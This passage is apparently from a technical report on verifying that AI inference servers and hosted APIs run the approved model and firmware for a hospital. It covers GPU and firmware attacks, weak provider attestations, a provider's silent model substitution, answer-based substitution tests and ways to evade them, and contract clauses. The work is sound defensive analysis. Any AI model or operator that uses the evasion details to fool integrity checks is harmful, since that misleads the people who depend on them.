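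Hashing the weights also wouldn't have exposed GPUBreach's change to the mathematics library. The check would also have to cover the GPU's program code, and the program doing the hashing would need protection from the same attacker. An attacker who controlled the driver could give that program a clean copy to hash. A few medical questions with known answers, sent at random times, would catch a model that had collapsed, whether the fault was in its weights or its code, but would probably miss one that had changed only its advice on chest pain.

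### Which check catches which attack

"Detects" in this table means that a correctly configured verifier would reject the server.

| Attack | Which earlier check detects it | What else helps | Limits of that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The register of approved processors, if the stolen key comes from a machine that isn't on it | Locked racks, inspection after repairs, proof of location | The provider's own staff can open the racks, and a stolen key works from anywhere |
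| Management-controller flaws | Measured boot, if the attacker turns off Secure Boot or changes the start-up software | An isolated management network, fast updates, a password on the firmware menu | Someone with legitimate access to that network can still attack; a menu password doesn't stop direct writes to the chip |
| Supermicro validation flaws | A signed measurement of all the controller's stored firmware | Firmware updates and fewer administrators | The first fix was incomplete, and a measurement that relies on the same table may miss the change |
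| AMD microcode flaw | Processor attestation with a minimum microcode version | BIOS updates and strict control of administrator rights | On a rented server, the provider decides when to install the update |
| Changes to the model in memory by privileged software | None directly; IMA may record the attacker's program if it runs from a file | Confidential-computing mode and periodic re-hashing | Neither helps if the attacker controls the confidential virtual machine |
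| GPUHammer | None | ECC, no sharing of GPUs, test questions | ECC costs speed and memory, and test questions miss subtle changes |
| GPUBreach | None directly; IMA may record an unapproved program | ECC, no sharing of GPUs, re-hashing of code as well as weights | The IOMMU doesn't stop it, and an attacker who controls the host can falsify the re-hash |
| GPUThor | None directly; IMA may record an unapproved program | No sharing of GPUs, and an alarm when the GPU's count of corrected errors rises | ECC repairs single flips but can miss three; the attack may succeed before anyone responds to the alarm |

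## Checking a hosted service from outside

Suppose the hospital group opens a small clinic without buying servers for it. The clinic sends its requests to the API of a provider that advertises the same 70-billion-parameter model. The group can't inspect the provider's machines, so its only evidence of what they run is the text it sends and receives and, with some providers, an attestation.

Renting is often cheaper than owning hardware for small users. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, puts the cost of owning two small AI computers at $460 to $480 a month over two years. With API prices well below $1 per million tokens, the owner would have to process more than half a billion tokens a month to break even.

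### A public test of attested providers

*Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that tests the attestations of hosted AI services every day. Andrew Miller runs it, according to Bednar, and by August it covered about twenty providers. A program requests the evidence for each model and scores it on eight layers, made up of seven separate checks and an overall result:

| Check | What it establishes |
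|---|---|
| Nonce | The report is fresh |
| Processor report | A genuine confidential virtual machine produced it |
| Key in the report | The encryption or signing key belongs to that virtual machine |
| GPU | The GPU passed NVIDIA's attestation |
| Key address | The signing address matches the key |
| Software | The evidence includes a digest of the configuration file that lists the programs |
| Backend | The evidence also covers the machine behind the provider's gateway |

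A gateway is a server that receives requests and passes them to the machines running the models.

The program can't determine whether an operator has a back door or whether customers can see software changes. Manual reviews cover these questions and rate each service Stage 0 or Stage 1, with Stage 1 being better. In May 2026, Tinfoil was at Stage 1, and so was NEAR AI if the customer used a strict client program. RedPill, which resells models from several hosts, was at Stage 0. Venice's infrastructure was at Stage 0 or 1, depending on the host. Venice's instructions for AI agents were at Stage 0 because they included none of the standard verification steps.

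Only one of the 22 entries in the May results passed overall, a GLM-5 model on Venice. It passed despite failing the backend check, presumably because the registry doesn't require that check for Venice's design. The other 21 results aren't evidence of cheating. For 11 of them, the program got no usable evidence, sometimes because a connection timed out or a model name no longer existed. These 11 included all six Tinfoil entries, despite Tinfoil's good manual review. If the clinic's client didn't send records without evidence, as it shouldn't, such failures would interrupt the clinic's service.

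### Genuine evidence, wrong model

On May 5, 2026, a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, and the service silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The client was a strict version of Hermes Agent, an open-source AI agent. It caught the mismatch because it compares the model name in the attestation with the name in the request.

The registry doesn't list a cause. The provider may have retired the DeepSeek model and pointed its name to a replacement. Redirecting the name keeps customers' programs running but changes the answers they get without warning. The cloud platform Heroku returns an error when a customer requests a model after its retirement date, which is safer for a clinic.

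The attestation for the Qwen machine may have been genuine, and a client that checked only the hardware signatures would have accepted it. The name check is good at catching mistakes and careless substitutions, but a dishonest provider could run software that reports the expected name for any model.

Every model in RedPill's Phala catalogue ran on a development version of the operating system, with a remote login service and debugging tools. At start-up, a script could give the operator's login key full administrator rights. The attestation measured this script accurately, but anyone who logged in that way might have been able to read customers' requests. Dstack-TEE's *dstack examples*, a guide to the underlying open-source framework, had included an instruction for GPU users to deploy on a development version.

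NEAR AI's gateway had a setting for a list of approved software digests, but the list was empty. The gateway therefore accepted any confidential virtual machine on an up-to-date Intel platform, whatever program it was running.

The fourth weakness was in Phala's *private-ai-verifier*, a checking tool that can return `model_verified: true` for models from Tinfoil, RedPill and NEAR AI. According to the registry, the tool decoded the signed tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures. Anyone able to alter a token on its way to the tool could have changed a failure into a pass. The registry uses the same code, so its own results have this weakness too.

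In these cases, the problem was in the software the operator ran or the evidence the client accepted, and the hardware could still be working correctly and producing genuine evidence. Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's attested AI service before its launch, similarly warns in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that every unmeasured input and missing check can become a vulnerability. Meta has patched the flaws the auditors found.

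The hospital can prevent most of these problems with stricter rules in its own client:

| Weakness | What the client should require |
|---|---|
| Another model answers | The requested name in the evidence and, if available, the approved digest of the weights |
| The operator can log in | A production operating system on the hospital's approved list |
| Any program passes | A software digest that the hospital or its auditor has reviewed |
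| Nobody checks the token's signature | A valid signature under a key that the hospital obtained independently |
| A failed check doesn't stop the request | No patient data sent until every check passes |

### What the providers have fixed

NEAR AI had already made some repairs in March and April, removing an address that its operator could have changed to redirect requests and making the gateway check each backend before using it. The empty list was still there in May. In August, NEAR AI (2026) added Intel as an independent verifier, so customers no longer have to rely on NEAR AI's own verdict. Intel's signed token shows that the workload is in a genuine, unmodified confidential virtual machine on an approved platform. NEAR AI doesn't say that the token identifies the model, so the token might not have revealed May's substitution.

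A customer can close some of the remaining gaps without waiting for the provider. *bitrouter-attestation 1.0.0-alpha.17* is an open-source client for NEAR AI that matches the model name, pins the approved measurements and rejects the service if evidence is missing. According to comments in its code, an earlier version accepted platforms with known vulnerabilities because their signatures were still valid, and checked only measurements that a malicious operating system could have forged.

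Bednar, who writes a client for Venice, audited Phala's gateway in August on the route that Venice uses and found it still running a development image. The attestation didn't show whether the operator had added a login key. The gateway checked the next machine but didn't refuse the request if that check failed, and the evidence didn't cover the serving software or the model's weights. Bednar still considers the attestation far better evidence than a promise not to keep logs.

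By November, Phala said its gateway refuses a request if it can't verify the next machine. But its development kit still doesn't check whether the operating system is a production or development version, and Phala tells customers to use a separate verifier for that. Customers also need their own list of approved software.

Providers can claim more in their product descriptions than the evidence supports. RedPill says its attestation includes a model hash that proves the exact version. But Phala, whose machines run some of RedPill's models, warns that a successful audit doesn't establish where the weights came from for every provider. RedPill also offers more than 250 models behind a protected gateway, but only some run on protected hardware. In *Private inference*, Chutes tells buyers not to rely on the letters "TEE" (trusted execution environment) in a model's name.

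### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the evidence doesn't cover the weights, the hospital can test the model through its answers. It needs its own copy of the approved model to calculate how likely that model was to generate each answer. Another model will sometimes generate words that have a very low probability under the approved one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for providers that secretly send only some requests to a cheaper model. It starts with the surprisal of each token, which is −ln(*p*) for a token with probability *p*. For each answer, it computes

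*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer with an expected surprisal of 120, a standard deviation of 10 and an actual surprisal of 155 has a *z* of 3.5. The test counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight out of 200.

An honest provider may use a different temperature or add a penalty for repeated words. These settings shift all the scores together, while partial substitution gives only some answers unusual scores. The test therefore finds the temperature that best centers the scores before it counts the unusual ones. It sets the limit using answers from a local copy run under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

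The following results are for Qwen3.8-27B, with another model answering 10% of 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Secret substitute | Detected with short answers | Detected with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

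The last row is a serious gap because the previous release is an obvious substitute. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help with the long answers.

Each test cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, but the claimed models had only 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. The hospital's 140 GB reference copy wouldn't fit on a single H100, so the hospital would need to rent a larger machine for the test.

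Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 ordinary endpoints, which are separate providers' versions of the same service. The highest rate was 6.9%, which would produce about 3.6 false alarms a year in weekly testing, so the hospital should repeat a failed test before accusing the provider. An endpoint that added its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. The hospital would want to know about such a prompt, but the alarm doesn't prove that the provider changed the model.

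The test is poor at finding quantized copies. Eight endpoints openly used four-bit weights. With short answers, the test flagged each of them at most 1.3% of the time. With long answers, it flagged the five Gemma endpoints between 2% and 53% of the time and never flagged the three Qwen endpoints.

A dishonest provider could also recognize unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem. The hospital's test questions should look like ordinary clinical work but contain nothing that could identify a patient. The hospital should send them at irregular times from its usual account.

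### Recomputing sampled answers

The hospital can catch smaller changes if it knows the random numbers the provider used. The serving software adds random noise to the model's token scores, then picks the token with the highest total. If both sides start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this into a test. With score ℓᵢ for token *i*, temperature *T* and noise *g*ᵢ, the total is

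*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

In the earlier choice between "10" and "100" milligrams, the scores were 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the shared seed gives noise of 0.4 and 0.9, so the totals are 2.4 and 0.9 and the hospital expects "10". If the provider returned "100", the gap of 1.5 between the totals would be too large for a rounding difference. If the totals had been 2.401 and 2.400, an honest provider could have returned either token because of rounding.

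Karvonen and colleagues found that machines running the model as specified agreed on more than 98% of tokens. By averaging the gaps, they distinguished a four-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a less precise format for the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Checking an answer takes less machine time than generating it, because the hospital can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, typically with three to five times the throughput.

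The provider has to accept a seed or reveal the one it used. At a temperature of zero there is no random noise, so the hospital can run this test on any openly available model today, but the results may not apply to requests with other settings.

The hospital also has to allow for differences in hardware and software. On one model, the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the two sides used different GPUs. Using another serving program produced differences about as large as those from reduced precision. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured where answers from different serving programs first diverge on four sets of test questions. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove substitution, and the hospital should first record how much results differ between machines running the promised model and settings.

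It doesn't have to recompute every answer. If the provider substitutes a fraction *f* of answers at random and the hospital checks *n* of them, the chance that its sample includes at least one substitute is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a service uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers, a random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one from the substitute. If it does so for 1% of its answers, the chance falls to 26%. The sampled answers also have to be long enough for the test to recognize a substitute.

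A closed model is harder to check because the hospital doesn't have the weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a system for such models, AFTUNE, in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers and commits to digests of the values passing between them. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and an attested environment on the provider's side recomputes them without revealing the weights. This needs the provider's cooperation and trusted hardware, so it can't replace attestation for a customer who distrusts both the provider and the hardware.

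### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider ran a particular closed model, without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without a copy of the model.

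Generating proofs is still too slow for a clinic. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus another 986 seconds to generate the commitment. At that speed, proving a 200-token medication summary would take about 45 hours, and the hospital's model is more than five times as large.

Published slowdown figures also need checking. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines a 2026 paper that reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times, but the paper's own timings, 0.008 seconds for the computation and 0.6 seconds for the proof, give a factor of only 75. noze also quotes one system's developers, who warn that "full soundness still requires verifying every layer". A buyer should therefore ask whether a proof covers the whole model or only part of it.

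A proof can't show that the committed weights are the ones the buyer wanted. If the provider committed to a quantized copy from the start, every proof about that copy would still be valid. The provider may also have read and stored the clinic's request while producing the proof.

### Which providers offer attestation

Many of the options come from specialist companies. Phala's *Private Inference* lists models available through one gateway, including its own and those from Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, 0G, Fortanix and Chutes. It states an overhead of 5% to 15%.

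Microsoft offers the attested Azure service that Bicakci cites. In March 2026, Tinfoil, which competes with the large cloud companies, said that only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential virtual machines with GPUs. It said that both limited customers to one H100 per machine and had few available. The hospital's 16-bit model wouldn't fit on one H100. Tinfoil also said that existing services didn't attest the customer's application by default, so the hospital would have to add that attestation itself.

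Apple, Google and Meta run attested systems for AI features in their own products, but a clinic can't simply use those as a general API. The confidential-inference design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs isn't available as a service. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company won't keep their requests or answers after processing. It also previews a safety system in which customers can control the encryption keys for stored content. These measures protect privacy, but the announcement doesn't mention attestation of the model or firmware.

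### Choosing checks for the clinic

| What the provider offers | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Attestation and an open model | Verify every connection with a strict client, and test the answers each month |
| An open model without attestation | Test the answers each week, and recompute a sample if the provider supports it |
| Attestation and a closed model | Verify every connection, and ask for a digest of the weights and independent sampling like AFTUNE's |
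| A closed model without attestation | Ask for a fixed model version, and look for changes in the answers to a private set of questions |

For an attested service, testing the answers is most useful when the attestation evidence doesn't cover the weights, as on Bednar's Venice route. Attestation is still necessary for privacy, because a provider could run the right model and also copy every patient record. The client also has to check the attestation. According to Tinfoil's *Hermes Agent* documentation, ordinary OpenAI-compatible programs don't automatically verify Tinfoil's attestation when they connect. If the clinic used such a program, it would send its records before anyone had checked the evidence.

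Without attestation, the hospital can learn something about the model from its answers but almost nothing about the firmware. A provider with compromised management controllers could return the same text as one with clean servers. Ansari found none of the twenty methods in *Beyond Training* adequate against a highly capable, state-level provider.

The hospital can check the least when the model is closed and the service offers no attestation. If it saves the answers to 200 private questions on the first day and asks them again each month, it may notice when the provider changes the model, though random sampling and software updates can also change the answers. But if the provider substituted a cheaper model before the first day, the saved answers would already come from the substitute, so later tests wouldn't reveal it.

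## Writing the requirement into a purchase contract

The hospital needs its suppliers' help with many of these checks. A server maker may be the only company that can provide altered firmware for testing, and only a hosting provider can warn customers before it changes a model. Suppliers have more reason to agree to help before the hospital has paid. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, writes that companies using AI systems have no cryptographic assurance that they are getting the model named in their contract. Some providers now offer partial evidence, but a buyer who relies on it should have the provider's promise in writing.

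The hospital will probably need several contracts. The server maker can make promises about firmware and keys, the model's publisher can sign the model, and whoever installs the serving software can connect the signed model to the server's firmware and keys. If the model is free, the hospital may have no contract with its publisher. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, but told US congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). For such a model, the hospital should name itself or its installer as the signer and keep any original signature from the publisher.

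### Ten clauses and their tests

The hospital's lawyers would have to adapt these clauses to local law. Any result other than the one in the last column is a failure.

| Clause | What the supplier promises | The supplier passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enforcement | Every host, management controller and accelerator refuses firmware without an accepted signature, and the supplier has closed all debug and development settings | On a spare server, altered images don't run on any of the three and the originals do; readings from all 200 servers show no open setting |
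| 2. Device keys | Each of these components has its own private key, certified under a root that the contract names | All 2,000 components answer a new challenge, no key appears twice, and every identifier is on the delivery list |
| 3. Reference values | The supplier publishes signed values for every firmware release before shipping it, including emergency fixes | The hospital can download the values first, and every measurement they should cover matches on a pilot server |
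| 4. Signed model | A named signer signs one manifest of all the model's files | The server loads the approved files but refuses a copy with one changed byte, one with a different tokenizer, one signed by somebody else and one with no signature |
| 5. Model in the evidence | Each server's signed evidence includes digests of the loaded model, any adapter and the start-up settings | The verifier rejects a server running a validly signed model that isn't on the approved list, and accepts it again with the approved model |
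| 6. Independent checking | The hospital can check the evidence with its own program, a published format and stored data | With the supplier's online services blocked for a day, the verifier accepts an approved server and rejects an altered one |
| 7. Notice | The supplier reports a stolen key or an exploited flaw within 24 hours, and lists the affected devices within 72 | In a yearly drill, the hospital names a signing certificate and receives a correct list of the devices that rely on it within 72 hours |
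| 8. Support | Every component gets security fixes, reference values and revocation data for seven years | The supplier gives an end date for each firmware item, none of them too early, and misses no promised fix |
| 9. Repair | Whoever repairs a server signs a record of the parts removed and fitted | After an accelerator swap, the verifier rejects the server until it has the record, then accepts it |
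| 10. New algorithms | The hardware can check quantum-resistant signatures on firmware, and the owner can switch off the old kind | A spare server runs an image with only the new signature, refuses an altered copy and, after the switch, refuses an image with only the old signature |

The 2,000 keys in clause 2 belong to 200 hosts, 200 management controllers and 1,600 accelerators. The test can't show whether the factory kept copies of the device secrets, so the hospital needs a written warranty and, if the supplier agrees, an independent audit of the factory.

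The test for clause 5 uses a validly signed model because a signature check alone would accept last year's version.

Clause 10 has become more urgent. On December 2, the NSA warned that buying systems without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Days earlier, Anthropic published research on using a powerful model to attack lattice cryptography, the family that includes ML-DSA. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The NSA has left its lattice-based standards unchanged. For boot code that nobody can replace, the hospital should ask for a hash-based scheme such as LMS, or the ability to require two signatures of different types.

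### When a test fails

The hospital could hold back 20% of the price until all 200 servers have passed. A server that fails goes into quarantine. The supplier then has ten working days to explain and fix the problem, because the cause may be as harmless as a missing certificate. A mismatch that nobody can explain still counts as a failure. If the server fails again, the hospital can return it for a refund.

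The contract should let the hospital reject the whole order for some failures. For example, if altered firmware runs on the spare server because of a design flaw, all 200 servers probably have the same flaw. The contract should also name an independent laboratory to settle disputes and require both sides to keep the attestation reports and logs.

### Adapting the clauses to rented and hosted systems

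| Setting | What to demand | Evidence that counts | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned servers | All ten clauses | The hospital's own tests and verifier results | Quarantine, repair, then refund |
| Rented servers | Clauses 2 to 7, a list of approved machines, and security updates within 30 days | Signed reports from the rented machines, and a laboratory's refusal test on the same server model | Withhold keys and records; the provider supplies another machine within four hours and charges nothing for the failed one |
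| Hosted service | A named model version, precision and system prompt; 30 days' notice of changes; an error message instead of a substitute model | Attestation at each connection that includes the digest of the weights | Send no patient data; the provider explains within five working days, and the hospital may leave without a penalty |

A customer who rents servers can't write altered firmware to the provider's storage chips, so a laboratory has to run that test on a similar machine. The list of approved machines guards against attestation keys stolen from other servers. The hospital depends on the provider's update schedule for fixes to the machines it rents, so the contract needs a deadline for those fixes.

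If a hosted service offers no attestation, the hospital has to rely on testing the answers. A failed test should oblige the provider to explain the result, but shouldn't trigger a penalty by itself. At API-TAIL's highest false-alarm rate for ordinary endpoints, 6.9%, an honest provider would fail two independent tests in a row about 0.5% of the time. But a harmless cause, such as different serving software, could make both tests fail.

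A single clinic is unlikely to persuade a large provider to change its standard terms. It could buy through a hospital group, or choose a provider that already publishes the evidence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, so a hospital buying servers now should write those duties into the contract. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance isn't binding, but regulators are expected to use it.

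The Act overlaps with several of the clauses:

| What the Act requires | What the contract should add |
|---|---|
| An early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and details within 72; makers must also tell affected users, but with no deadline in hours | The same deadlines for telling the hospital |
| At least five years of support, unless people are likely to use the product for less time | Seven years, for every component |
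| A software bill of materials, which the maker may keep from the customer | A copy with every release |
| Protection of data, programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user" | The refusal tests and the full list of settings |
| Security updates that stay available for at least ten years | Reference values that stay available for as long |

The table leaves out some exceptions. For a tailor-made product, a business customer can agree to give up the secure default settings and free security updates, so the hospital should check an integrator's contract for such a term. A software maker may fix only its newest version if customers can move to it at no cost. If the hospital has approved an older version of its serving software, the contract should say how long that version will get fixes.

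The Act excludes devices covered by the EU's medical-device regulations and spare parts that replace identical components. It may also exclude a hosted API sold on its own, because it covers remote processing only when a hardware or software product needs it to work. When the Act applies, public buyers must take its requirements into account in procurement. A CE mark doesn't always mean that anyone outside the company has tested the product, because under one of the Act's procedures the maker declares conformity "on its sole responsibility".

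The Act's security requirements don't mention attestation, and a supplier doesn't have to prove which model is running to meet them. If a high-risk AI product meets them and its supplier declares the level of protection, the product can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. The supplier could do all this without giving customers a digest of the model.

### US rules and voluntary guidance

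For US national security systems, the 2027 deadline for quantum-resistant algorithms is a binding purchasing rule, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. The body that certifies commercial products for these systems won't require CNSA 2.0 until January 1, 2028, according to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, so a product certified in 2027 might lack the new signatures. A June 2026 executive order requires other federal agencies to use quantum-resistant digital signatures in high-value and high-impact systems by 2031. These rules specify which algorithm a signature must use, but they don't require anyone to sign a model.

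NIST's firmware resilience guidelines and the NSA's December 2025 guidance on Secure Boot settings are advisory, but the hospital can make them binding on a supplier by writing them into its contract. For example, the contract could require NIST's "Resilient" level for a named list of components. Both documents cover firmware and start-up software, so meeting them doesn't establish which weights a server has loaded.

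RAND's security levels for model weights are also voluntary. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define each level by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable cyber organizations, in their routine operations |
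| 5 | The same organizations, when the target is a top priority |

A publisher might require one of these levels before it lets the hospital store the model's weights. The hospital should be careful about promising level 4 for an ordinary machine room. The levels concern theft, so a company could protect its best model at level 5 and still serve customers a cheaper one.

### A ban that depends on knowing the model

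*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report that the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published on November 20 about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen make a non-binding recommendation to bar these models from federal contract work. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that much of the use "is hard to track", and one group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

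Federal law already restricts government purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment, and an agency can usually identify equipment by its maker, but a downloaded model may leave no invoice. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, but IANS reports that spending can be a poor measure of how widely companies use such models.

A list of forbidden digests wouldn't be enough to enforce the ban, because customizing a model's weights changes their digest. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. An agency would also need provenance records linking each customized or quantized model to the original. It could require contractors to record the digest and base model behind every answer, then request the records for a random sample of answers. Without attestation, the agency would have to trust the contractor to keep those records accurately.

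### Using the same evidence for regulation

Regulators may want to know whether a company is serving the model that passed its safety tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Ansari points out that the threshold doesn't count the computation used for inference. A company could make a model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, without further training.

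Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty methods have commercial technology in production, but this doesn't establish that a regulator could rely on them. Methods rated one level less ready need roughly two to three more years, and those at the level below that need five to ten. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods, giving the same rating on five and a rating one step more cautious on the other two.

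Baker and colleagues examine whether countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared computing followed the rules, and that nobody was hiding more. Attestation can help with the declared computing, but a secret data centre wouldn't send any reports. The paper therefore combines six methods:

| Method | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
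|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some are common, but technical problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, but their effectiveness is unclear |
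| Interviews with staff | Have precedents, but their effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Has precedents, but its effectiveness is unclear |

According to the paper, countries will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. That is a much harder test than the hospital's, because a server maker wants to be paid and can be sued, while a government breaking a treaty may be willing to open its own chips. The proposals also concern thousands of AI chips running for months, so the hospital's 1,600 accelerators would probably be too few to matter for them.

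### Objections to these requirements

**The hospital still depends on the chip maker.** Clause 6 lets the hospital check its accelerators itself, but only against NVIDIA's data. The contract could require notice before any non-emergency revocation. Buying from a second maker would help only if that maker's accelerators can also produce signed evidence. No purchase clause removes the problem of untrusted suppliers, which Baker and colleagues list among the severe security challenges of using chip features for verification.

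Owners can fairly complain that accelerators that accept only their maker's firmware take away their freedom to change their machines. On the host, the hospital can enrol its own keys and approve its own software, and the Cyber Resilience Act's wording protects against changes that the *user* hasn't authorized. Measured boot doesn't block changes, but others can act on what it reports. For example, a model publisher could refuse to release its weights to a server with an unfamiliar operating system, so the hospital's contract with the publisher should list the approved configurations and require 30 days' notice before the publisher drops one.

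The hospital may also want to keep a server after support ends. For parts whose firmware only the maker can sign, the contract could require a final update that lets them also accept firmware signed with the hospital's key. This is safer than having the maker hand over its signing key, which other customers' machines still trust. The update should work only on the serial numbers in the order, because other customers may object if it could run on their machines.

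**Repair shops and small suppliers could be shut out.** If the verifier accepts repair records only from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can charge what it likes for repairs. The hospital should be able to add an independent repairer's key to its list, and the manufacturer should have to sell that repairer certified parts. A small supplier may struggle to publish reference values for everything it sells. The hospital could require signed measurements for the host, management controller, network cards and accelerators, but accept a reported version number for a power supply. This is a weaker check on the power supply, but it lets more suppliers compete.

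These requirements make the purchase more expensive. A spare server for destructive tests adds 0.5% to an order of 200. Lost speed in confidential-computing mode could cost far more, so the hospital should include a performance clause in the contract and test compliance by running its own workload with the protections off and then on. Limiting the slowdown to 5% would cap the loss at the equivalent of ten servers. Staff also have to maintain the approved lists for seven years. A small clinic that can't afford this may be better off with an attested hosted service.

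**Verification could concentrate power.** The same features that let a buyer reject a server could let a government or chip maker switch off computers it objects to. Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The hospital can apply the second idea by refusing any remote shutdown function that the supplier can use alone.

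**Passing the tests could make people careless.** The evidence doesn't show that a medication summary is correct. Microsoft warns that attestation doesn't limit what a model does once someone has manipulated it through its inputs. If the model can take actions, such as ordering a drug, a separate program should allow only approved actions, and a person should confirm the dangerous ones. A supplier might also argue that the hospital accepted any remaining flaws when the servers passed. The contract should state that passing a test doesn't waive the hospital's claims for defects the test couldn't detect.
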